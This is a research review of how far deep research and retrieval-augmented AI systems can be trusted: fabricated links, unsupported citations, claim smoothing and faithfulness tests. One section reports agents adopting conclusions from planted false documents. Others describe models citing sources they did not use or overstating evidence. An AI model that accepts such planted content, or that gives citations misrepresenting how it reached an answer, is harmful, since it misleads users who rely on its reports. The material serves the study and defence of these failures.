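chance that the page is right = s(1 − m) / (s(1 − m) + m(1 − s))

Suppose a retrieved page is right 95 per cent of the time. If the model's memory is right 80 per cent of the time on similar questions, then when the two conflict, the page is the better choice 83 per cent of the time. If its memory is right 99 per cent of the time, as it might be for the boiling point of water, that figure falls to 16 per cent. A model that always follows the page will therefore sometimes replace a correct memory with a false statement, so it needs to judge how well it knows each fact.

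Retrieved text may fully support a false statement or fail to support a true one. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that error detectors often confuse truth with support, and flag true statements merely because the model drew them from memory. Their detector uses different methods to estimate the chance that a statement is true, depending on whether the retrieved text supports it.

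#### False documents

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a deep research agent accepts a false source. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and had a model write documents that supported it. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with three models. A report that mentioned the false conclusion counted as a failure only if it endorsed it.

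Without the false documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one document, 54.7 per cent did. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0 per cent with three. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered either, but other features did:

| Condition | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Document in the style of a research paper | 61.0% |
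| Document in the style of a social-media post | 37.5% |
| From a high-authority institution | 61.0% |
| From a low-authority institution | 46.2% |
| Introduced before research began | 40.5% |
| Introduced just before the final writing | 85.5% |

The effect of timing suggests that later research gives an agent some chance to contradict or displace a false document. Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted the false conclusion, in 27 per cent of reports with one document and 54 per cent with three.

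The models could recognise the documents as false when checking them was the whole task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading, and those five included the three models that ran the agents. But these three often failed to recognise the same documents as false when they came up in the middle of a long piece of research.

DeerFlow's failure rate was between 60 and 76 per cent, depending on the model. Telling it to verify its evidence reduced the rate to between 37 and 57 per cent, and having a second agent check every claim in the finished report reduced it to between 20 and 58 per cent. For one model, the two defences together worked slightly worse than either alone, possibly because the checking agent searched the same pool of documents and found the false ones again.

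These figures measure what happens once a false document reaches the agent, not how often an agent encounters one on the open web. The test may also be harder than usual because some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist, and the agent was unlikely to find a page that contradicted them.

### Errors that arise between agents

An agent can also introduce an error while passing on good material. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) examines where such errors arise in three open-source deep research systems. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Nvidia's AI-Q also has a separate planner, and MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

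The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They counted a mistake if the material did not support the sentence, or if the agent had relied on uncited material or lost citations along the way. The percentages of sampled sentences with a mistake were:

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 22.0 | – | – |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
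| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Searchers that summarised one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher combined all the pages a query found, and most of its sentences contained a mistake. When it only copied extracts from single pages, 3.8 per cent of its sentences contained one.

The team then worked backwards from faulty sentences in the final reports. In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of these errors came from the orchestrator and 14.8 per cent from the researchers, even though the researchers made mistakes more than twice as often. Many of the researchers' sentences never reached the report. The method is also biased towards attributing errors to the orchestrator, because it checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first agent found to have made a mistake. If a researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator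 then dropped its citation, the error would be attributed only to the orchestrator.

The kind of mistake varied too. About 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were statements that the agent's material did not support, and most of the rest were faulty citations. In TrajectoryKit, which ran every agent on a small model, 95 per cent of the errors were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's strength matters more than the arrangement of agents, but they did not run the same system with different models. Their automatic method agreed with human judges on only 76 per cent of 50 test sentences.

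Two simple repairs to AI-Q targeted the places where mistakes arose. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gains could be partly due to chance.

### Which errors can each place correct?

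Only training and retrieval can supply a fact that the model lacks. Training works best for facts that appear often in the data. Retrieval can supply recent and obscure facts, but it supplies false ones just as easily.

Post-training can teach a model to decline a question it would otherwise get wrong, which prevents a false answer but doesn't provide the correct one. Reasoning can recover a fact that the model has stored but cannot immediately produce, and can correct procedural mistakes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while R1 spelled the word out and counted one. But reasoning cannot answer a question if neither the weights nor the context contains the relevant information, and longer reasoning may only make the model more likely to guess.

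The harness can prevent errors in transmission by keeping each claim attached to the original text. An orchestrator that receives only a researcher's notes cannot detect an invented figure in them, but one that also has the source extract can compare the two. That comparison will not reveal errors in the source itself, because the notes and the extract will agree. To catch those, the system has to look for independent evidence, preferably before it starts to write.

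## Do cited sources support what the answer says?

Keeping a claim attached to its source helps only if the source supports the claim. Suppose a report concludes that a four-day working week raises productivity, and links to a trial in which output rose by 8 per cent. A reader can make four checks, each harder than the one before: whether the linked page exists, whether it is about the four-day week, whether it gives the 8 per cent figure, and whether the report's sources as a whole justify its conclusion.

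These checks do not show that the claim is true, so a grading prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) has a judge model assess the citation and the fact separately. For the citation, the judge may use only the sources the report cited; for the fact, it may use all the evidence supplied. The checks also do not show whether the model used the cited page when it wrote the sentence.

### Does the source exist?

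Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links that ten commercial systems produced in spring 2025. When a page did not load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale, meaning that a real page had gone offline, if the archive had a copy, and as hallucinated if it did not.

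Between 5 and 18 per cent of each system's links were dead, and 3 to 13 per cent had apparently never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3 per cent. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight ordinary search models. Google's agent accounts for that gap, since OpenAI's invented only 3.5 per cent. Four OpenAI search models had no stale links (dead links to pages that once existed), which suggests that they made up the addresses of their dead links instead of retrieving them.

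Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive raise them, because a real page that went offline before the archive saved it is counted as invented.

Three newer models also answered questions from 32 fields, and 8.2 per cent of the 168,021 links in their answers were dead. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 4.0 per cent in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in healthcare.

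Dead links are fairly easy to fix. The team gave the same three models a short program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of the links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5 per cent of the links in its final answers were still dead.

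Models also invent references to academic papers, especially when writing them from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) bases its title's conclusion on 24,518 responses from models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning helps somewhat. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) asked the model for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, without search, and found that the references were more verifiable at high reasoning effort than at low. This fits the earlier evidence that thinking helps a model recall stored facts.

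Some invented references reach the scientific literature because human authors don't check that the cited works exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 nonexistent citations appeared in 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in the *Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

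### Does the page back the sentence?

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions. Their software split the models' reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its links and downloaded the linked pages. A judge model then decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

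The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave links that worked at least 94 per cent of the time, and at least 80 per cent of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported the facts less often, from 39 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The two Gemini models scored 45 and 49 per cent. The three open models did worse on most measures and produced a usable cited report for only 17 to 40 per cent of the questions.

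#### Support falls as agents search more

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls that two models could make. The percentages of citations that supported the facts were:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

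At every setting, more than 92 per cent of the links worked and led to relevant pages. The team attributes the fall to information overload, because the models still find suitable pages but confuse what each one says. The experiments by Hirsch and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. In them, searchers that summarised one page at a time made far fewer mistakes than one that combined several pages.

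The exact size of the fall is less certain. The tables give percentages without the number of citations behind them, so 78.6 per cent could be 11 out of 14. GPT-5.4's results also change little between 30 and 100 calls, then drop by more than half at 150. A report based on two searches probably makes fewer and simpler claims, so the difficulty of the claims may differ between settings.

#### What counts as a failure

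Several of the scoring rules make the results look worse, and some may affect long reports more than short ones.

When a link comes at the end of a passage, the software also applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link. If a model writes two sentences of background and then a cited statistic, the statistic can pass while both background sentences fail, because the linked page may not cover the background.

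The software also judges each pair of sentence and link separately. Suppose a sentence says that sales rose in France and fell in Spain, and cites one page for each country. Neither page supports the whole sentence, so a strict judge would fail both citations. An agent that has read more pages is likely to write more sentences like this.

The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page (about 800 words) when deciding whether the page was relevant. The paper does not state whether the same limit applied when the judge checked facts. If it did, a figure on page 20 of a government report would count as missing.

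A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. The paper calls the result factual accuracy, but it measures whether cited pages support the claims, and many unsupported claims may be true. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but does not report how often people agreed with it.

#### Why an earlier test found much more support

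*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that cited pages supported 78 to 90 per cent of the statements in reports from four deep research agents. The best ordinary models with search reached 94 per cent, but two from Perplexity scored only 39 and 49 per cent. The test of 14 models took some of its questions from this benchmark, so the questions alone are unlikely to explain why the two tests' results differ.

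Results probably differ between tests largely because the tests count different things. Du and colleagues had a model extract statements and the URLs cited for them, merged duplicates, and checked each statement against the text of the cited page. They did not treat a link as also covering earlier sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. On 50 questions, Nvidia's AI-Q system scored 87.6 per cent for citation precision, which assesses the citations a report gives. It scored 64.5 per cent for citation recall, which is the share of all claims needing a source, cited or not, that have adequate support. In a smaller sample, recall was 58.7 per cent for AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader could not open, so a low score does not always mean that the system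 invented its claims.

Errors by the judge have little effect on the 2025 figures. Du and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's on 100 pairs. It agreed with 96 per cent of their "support" verdicts and 92 per cent of their "not support" verdicts, so it wrongly passed 8 per cent of bad citations. The true share can be estimated as:

true share supported = (measured share − 0.08) / (0.96 − 0.08)

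This raises the figure for OpenAI's agent from 78.0 to 79.5 per cent. The two tests used different models as well as different rules, so the lower figures from 2026 do not show that citations have got worse. Showing that would require scoring old and new reports in the same way.

### Does the evidence justify the conclusion?

A report can cite a suitable page for every sentence and still claim more than its sources show. For example, one report concluded that combining three ways of saving computation "ensures" that huge models can run without becoming much slower. Its sources had tested the three techniques separately, and none had shown that their benefits add up.

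Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing: stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than the cited documents allow. Their measure, SmoothScore, works as follows:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with any qualifications the report attached to them.
2. One agent searches the full text of every cited document for evidence in favour of each conclusion. Another searches for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
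3. A model sorts the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together.
4. A judge model decides how much the conclusion would have to change to match the evidence.

A score of 1 means the conclusion can stand, and a 2 means it needs an extra caveat. A 3 means its general direction holds, but its scope or certainty has to change. A 4 means it needs to be much narrower or openly mixed, and a 5 means it needs replacing.

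The team tested seven systems on four sets of questions. On the largest set, 65 questions about AI research, the results were:

| System | Mean score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
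| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

Gemini also cited the most documents. Systems that cited more also showed more smoothing. Within any one system, however, the number of documents was almost unrelated to the score, so the amount of material alone does not explain the problem.

Agents may leave out a finding's conditions partly because they read little of what they cite. Luna opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited and relied on search snippets for the rest. The median snippet was 585 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent of the pages it cited. A snippet often contains a paper's main result without the conditions under which it held.

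Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents, instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence, or both. The percentages of conclusions scoring 3 or more were:

| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29 | 61 |
| With instructions | 26 | 44 |
| With full documents | 23 | 51 |
| With both | 12 | 25 |

The reports written with both the documents and the instructions were 30 to 40 per cent longer than the originals but had slightly fewer conclusions. In one case, the original recommended against permanently freezing the parts of a model that hold old knowledge, while the longer report listed freezing as one of several possible methods.

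Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 96 per cent of the time. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with one of them almost as often. But that researcher confirmed only 62 per cent of the cases that the judge had scored 3 or higher, and saw a smaller gap between systems, with average scores of 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, compared with the judge's 1.71 and 3.04. Other judge models were much harsher. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna 2.88 and Gemini 4.42.

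All the judges put Luna first, DR Tulu second and Gemini third, so this ranking is better established than any of the percentages. The human check did not include the Claude models, so it cannot rule out that a judge from OpenAI favours OpenAI's writing over Anthropic's.

SmoothScore also uses only the documents that the report cites, so a report that accurately summarises studies from only one side of a dispute will score well.

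### Who checks the checker?

All of these tests rely on a person or a model to decide what a source supports, and both make mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared people with GPT-4o. Working separately, they gave the same verdict 56 per cent of the time, and most disagreements were about partial support. When people started from the model's labels and edited them, agreement rose to 72 per cent, perhaps because the labels influenced them. Where the two disagreed, another human judge sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first person. The 2025 judge agreed with people much more often, but on a simpler test that allowed only a yes or a no.

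More than one paper can be a valid citation for the same passage. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could identify the paper that a human author had cited in a given passage. The system succeeded 68.1 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for people. It also found other papers that would have been valid citations.

#### How reliable are experts?

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) set the harder task of deciding whether a sentence in a research report agrees with the wider scientific literature, regardless of what the report cites. They recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed questions in areas where they had published. Each specialist then checked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about.

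The researchers hid 143 sentences with known answers among the rest. Of these, 120 contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. Without help, the experts classified 60.8 per cent of the 143 correctly. Marking every sentence as unsupported would have scored 84 per cent, although the experts did not know how many errors to expect. They missed at least 33 of the planted errors, even if they also wrongly rejected all 23 sound sentences.

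The team then improved the labels through a process it calls Audit-then-Score:

1. The experts' own verdicts became the first version of the labels.
2. An AI agent checked the same sentences. Where it disagreed with a label, it submitted its verdict and evidence.
3. An expert compared the agent's case with the existing one, and changed the label only if the agent's was stronger.
4. The process continued with better agents, for three rounds in total.

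Accuracy on the hidden sentences rose to 80.4, then 85.3, then 90.9 per cent. In the first round, the experts corrected 22.4 per cent of the labels after seeing a correct agent. They resisted a wrong agent on 13.3 per cent and were misled by one on 2.8 per cent. The experts were therefore much better at judging two competing arguments than at finding the evidence themselves.

#### How reliable are automatic fact-checkers?

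Huang and colleagues used the finished labels to test automatic checkers on 621 sentences. All of the checkers in this table ran on GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Four tools that match short search results | 52.5–58.5% | negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one sentence at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

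About 59 per cent of the test sentences were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have been right about 59 per cent of the time. The four cheap tools did no better. They tended to reject a true sentence when no short extract confirmed it. GPT-Researcher instead accepted too many sentences. It accepted 99 per cent of the supported ones, but a third of all the sentences it accepted were unsupported.

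DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. It scored 87.2 per cent with GPT-5, but two versions of it had supplied the challenges in the last two audit rounds, so the labels may partly reflect its way of reasoning. Other teams' data provide a fairer test, and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it matched 84.6 per cent of the labels. The team raises this to 94.7 per cent after re-examining the disagreements, but it did not re-examine the cases where checker and label agreed, and both could be wrong in some of them.

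Excluding the planted errors, 27 per cent of the sentences tested from the reports were unsupported. The researchers had chosen important and risky sentences, so the rate for whole reports may be lower.

### What can a reader check?

A reader can test a link in seconds, and a program can test every link in a report almost for free. Checking whether a source supports a statement takes much longer. The graduate students who checked sentences for Hirsch and colleagues needed about ten minutes for each. In the 2025 test, OpenAI's agent averaged 41 supported statements per report and Google's averaged 111. Checking that many at the same speed would take about 7 and 18 hours, respectively. Running DeepFact-Eval on 41 sentences would cost about $48, and at 83 per cent accuracy, about seven of its verdicts would be wrong.

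Du and colleagues found that a PhD-level reviewer usually needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess a whole report, which is enough time to judge its coverage and argument but to check only a few of its sources. Checking a random sample can give some idea of the rest. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad citation follows the coverage formula, with the share of bad citations in place of the success rate. If a fifth of the citations are bad, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them 89 per cent of the time. But if all ten are sound, as many as a quarter of the others could still be bad. A sample also cannot show whether one particular figure is right, so a reader who plans to rely on a figure should check it first.

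To check a conclusion, the reader has to know what all the sources contain. In the SmoothScore tests, the documents behind a typical Luna report came to about 78,000 words, which would take 5 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Those behind a Gemini report came to about 255,000 words, which would take 17 hours. The supporting and sceptical agents extracted evidence for Luna's reports that was about a tenth as long as the full documents, so a person could read it in roughly half an hour. The reader would still depend on a model to have found the passages that count against the conclusion.

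## Can anyone show that the answer came from its sources?

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have read the answer there, or it may have already known the answer and looked for a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader who opens the document can confirm that it supports the answer, but not that the model got the answer from it.

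Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* to distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. They call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the claim. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and attaches a source afterwards. Some systems, including Anthropic's 2025 research system, add all their citations to a finished report. Such a report may well have come from the cited documents, but its citations do not record what the writing agent used.

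The difference matters when a source changes. A model that reads its answer from a medical guideline will change the answer when the guideline changes, but a model that answers from memory may repeat the old answer and cite the new guideline for it.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues devised a test of how a model chooses its citations. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers:

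1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a document that the model did not cite for those words.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the same words.

When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model named Carl Weathers. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that text too. It cited altered documents in 12 per cent of cases when they came from unrelated questions, and in 57 per cent when it had originally judged them relevant but not cited them. These figures exclude new answers that no longer contained the original words. Including those answers lowers the 57 per cent figure to 39 per cent.

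Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it could add a citation to the altered document without dropping a better one. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, allowed exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, a model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

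#### What the control adds

The test should count only citations that the planted words caused. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control:

effect = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The second term is zero for a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Deleting the planted words restores the original input, and because the software always picked the most probable token, the model repeats its original answer. The control had to be measured for passages taken from other questions. Without any planted words, models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

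The control makes the most difference for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the answer cited such a passage somewhere in all 69 cases without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. After planting, it still did so in 58 cases, a rate that would look alarming without the control.

#### Does training on correct answers help?

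Khan and Bhuyan used the test to compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three had learned from rewards for correct final answers, and R-Search also from rewards for its search steps. None of the rewards depended on citations. The table shows the percentage of claims whose citation moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited before:

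| Dataset | Starting model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

For the starting model on Natural Questions, 52 of 371 citations moved. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses ordinary web pages instead of Wikipedia and leads to longer answers, so a rate from one dataset does not describe a model in general.

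The training brought no detectable improvement. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, which on Natural Questions would mean halving the rate. Training could have cut the rate there by a third without the experiment detecting it. On RAGTruth the rate was too low to fall by 7 points, but the larger number of claims made the estimate more precise, and the plausible change for ReSearch ranged from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.2. The only statistically clear difference was a rise of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth.

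All four models received the same five passages and could not search. This kept the evidence equal, but the agents had been trained to search. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 per cent of the Natural Questions set, compared with 30 per cent for the starting model, so their scores do not cover the same questions. The result also does not show whether agents cite more faithfully when they choose their own searches.

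#### Has the planted passage become a source?

Once the words are added to a passage, a model told to answer from the passages has some reason to cite that passage. The Batman summary mentioned the Joker, and with the added words it also contained "Heath Ledger plays the", so a reader could piece the answer together. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection and have not checked the moved citations by hand.

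Their results with unrelated passages help to estimate how much it matters. A phrase planted in an unrelated passage gives less support, because the rest of the passage concerns something else. For the starting model, the effect fell from 14.0 to 10.8 per cent on Natural Questions and from 14.8 to 7.6 per cent on HAGRID. Partial support may therefore explain some of the moved citations, though a model that relies on superficial word matching would also be easier to mislead with a passage on the right topic.

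To check this objection, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which Command R+ had cited an altered document and gave the model that document alone. The model reproduced its original statement in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 per cent when it was given documents it had originally cited. Most altered documents were therefore not enough to produce the answer. But the check is rough, because the model often failed to reproduce the same wording even from the original documents.

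A moved citation also doesn't show how the model found the answer. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right passage and then picked the wrong citation number. A model can also answer entirely from memory and keep citing a suitable passage despite the planted words. The 14 per cent measures how easily matching words attract a citation, and the share of answers that came from memory could be higher or lower.

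### Removing or changing a source

To study the answer itself, researchers can delete a source and run the model again. If the answer changes, the source had some influence, but it may still have mattered even if the answer stays the same. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 with a document and 0.6 without it. The software picks the same word both times, although the document made it much more likely. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) prove in *ProvenAI* that, in general, when a model is confident in its words, a changed answer guarantees a shift in the underlying probabilities, but an unchanged answer does not rule one out.

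The example question for the removal test asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The system cited exactly the two documents it should have. But when the researchers removed each of its ten documents in turn, seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential, and one of the two cited documents did not. The scoring exaggerates this mismatch. It counts changed words, so rewording the answer registers as influence. The threshold for influence is normally the median score, so at least half the documents will usually count as influential.

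With access to the model's probabilities, researchers can measure smaller effects:

effect of a source = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except this one)

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends this measure to separate reading from memory. It discards negative effects, converts the rest into shares of their total, and treats a source as used if its share is at least average. Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, at least one source will reach the average whenever any effect is positive, however small. If three sources have effects of 0.002, 0 and 0, the first gets a 100 per cent share and counts as used, even though removing it made almost no difference.

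Repeated facts cause a further problem, because a model that loses one copy can read another. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested this on long illustrated documents. In 41 to 56 per cent of the cases concerned, the answer stayed correct when the marked copy of a fact was hidden but became wrong when every copy was hidden. Someone who hid only the marked copy would have concluded that the model did not need to read the fact. Search agents are likely to have the same problem, because web searches often return several pages that repeat the same press release.

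#### Changing a fact instead

Editing a source avoids some of these difficulties because the altered fact and the remembered one lead to different answers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had a model answer a question from five passages, picked a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and changed it everywhere in the passages. The model had used the passages if it then gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original.

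One model, asked when Apple made the first iPhone, followed the edited passages and answered 1967. For the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, it gave the true date, 1977, but cited three passages in which the date had been changed to 1952.

The share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3 per cent for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7 per cent. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

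Such figures are sensitive to the details of the test. An early version changed the text of passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true date in a title. Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. The rate also depends on the size of the change. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 8.5 per cent when the false date was two to five years off, and 17.6 per cent when it was more than a century off. A model that rejects an absurd date is using good judgement, so the smaller changes give a fairer estimate. The same model sometimes reported the false date but warned that it looked wrong, and Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages.

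They also tried standard classifiers that judge whether a passage supports a claim, but these identified answers from memory no better than chance. They attribute this to the model choosing a passage that agrees with its memory. In the edited runs, however, no passage agreed. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 35 answers from memory, and none of the passages it cited contained the value it stated. A careful reader would have caught nearly all of these, so the experiment mainly shows that the classifiers overlook wrong dates. The explanation does hold for ordinary use, where the source usually agrees with the model's memory and a support check therefore can't detect that the answer came from memory.

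### Swapping internal states

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two similar inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether its behaviour changes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) applied this to Llama-3.1-8B in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. In one run, the model had to name the capital of Uganda and was given a document stating that Kampala is the capital. In the other, the document was a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

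They measured how strongly the model preferred to open a bracket, which starts a citation, over ending the sentence with a full stop:

score = (patched − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

For example, suppose the preference is +4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's activity from the first run into the second raises the preference to +1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, which means that component would account for half of the difference.

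No single component determined whether the model cited the document. The model seemed first to detect that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Patching its internal state at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Components in the middle layers then passed this signal on. Disrupting one attention head, a unit that draws in information from elsewhere in the text, removed more than 60 per cent of the citing behaviour. The model's state at the answer, "Kampala", had less influence than van Dort and Heuss expected. They conclude that citation may depend on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

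They then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20 per cent restored over 90 per cent of missing citations. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, but 13 cases are too few to give a precise rate. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. The components clearly affect citation, but adjusting them does not make the model cite well.

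The evidence that the model relies on names alone is weaker. The irrelevant documents lacked both the name in the question and the fact that answered it, so comparing the two runs cannot show which omission mattered. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would separate the two. The planting results are consistent with van Dort and Heuss's conclusion, because a few matching words led to citations of passages that did not state the fact. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produced the answer, so they have not shown that the two processes are separate.

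### When memory and source both suffice

Removal tests are least reliable when a fact is both stored in the model's weights and stated in a document the model has been given. If researchers delete the document, the model can still answer from memory. They cannot easily delete one fact from the weights, but if they could, the model would read the answer from the document. A test that removes one source at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered, even though the model needed at least one of them.

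van Dort and Heuss argue that faithfulness "is not observable from input-output behavior alone". Two imaginary programs show where this is true. Both remember that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Program A copies the document's answer if there is one and otherwise uses its memory. Program B starts from its memory and replaces the answer only if the document contradicts it.

| The document gives | Program A | Program B |
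|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Berlin, from the document | Berlin, from memory |
| Bonn | Bonn, from the document | Bonn, from the document |
| No answer | Berlin, from memory | Berlin, from memory |

The two programs give the same answer in every row, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. In the first row they differ only internally, and van Dort and Heuss are right about that case.

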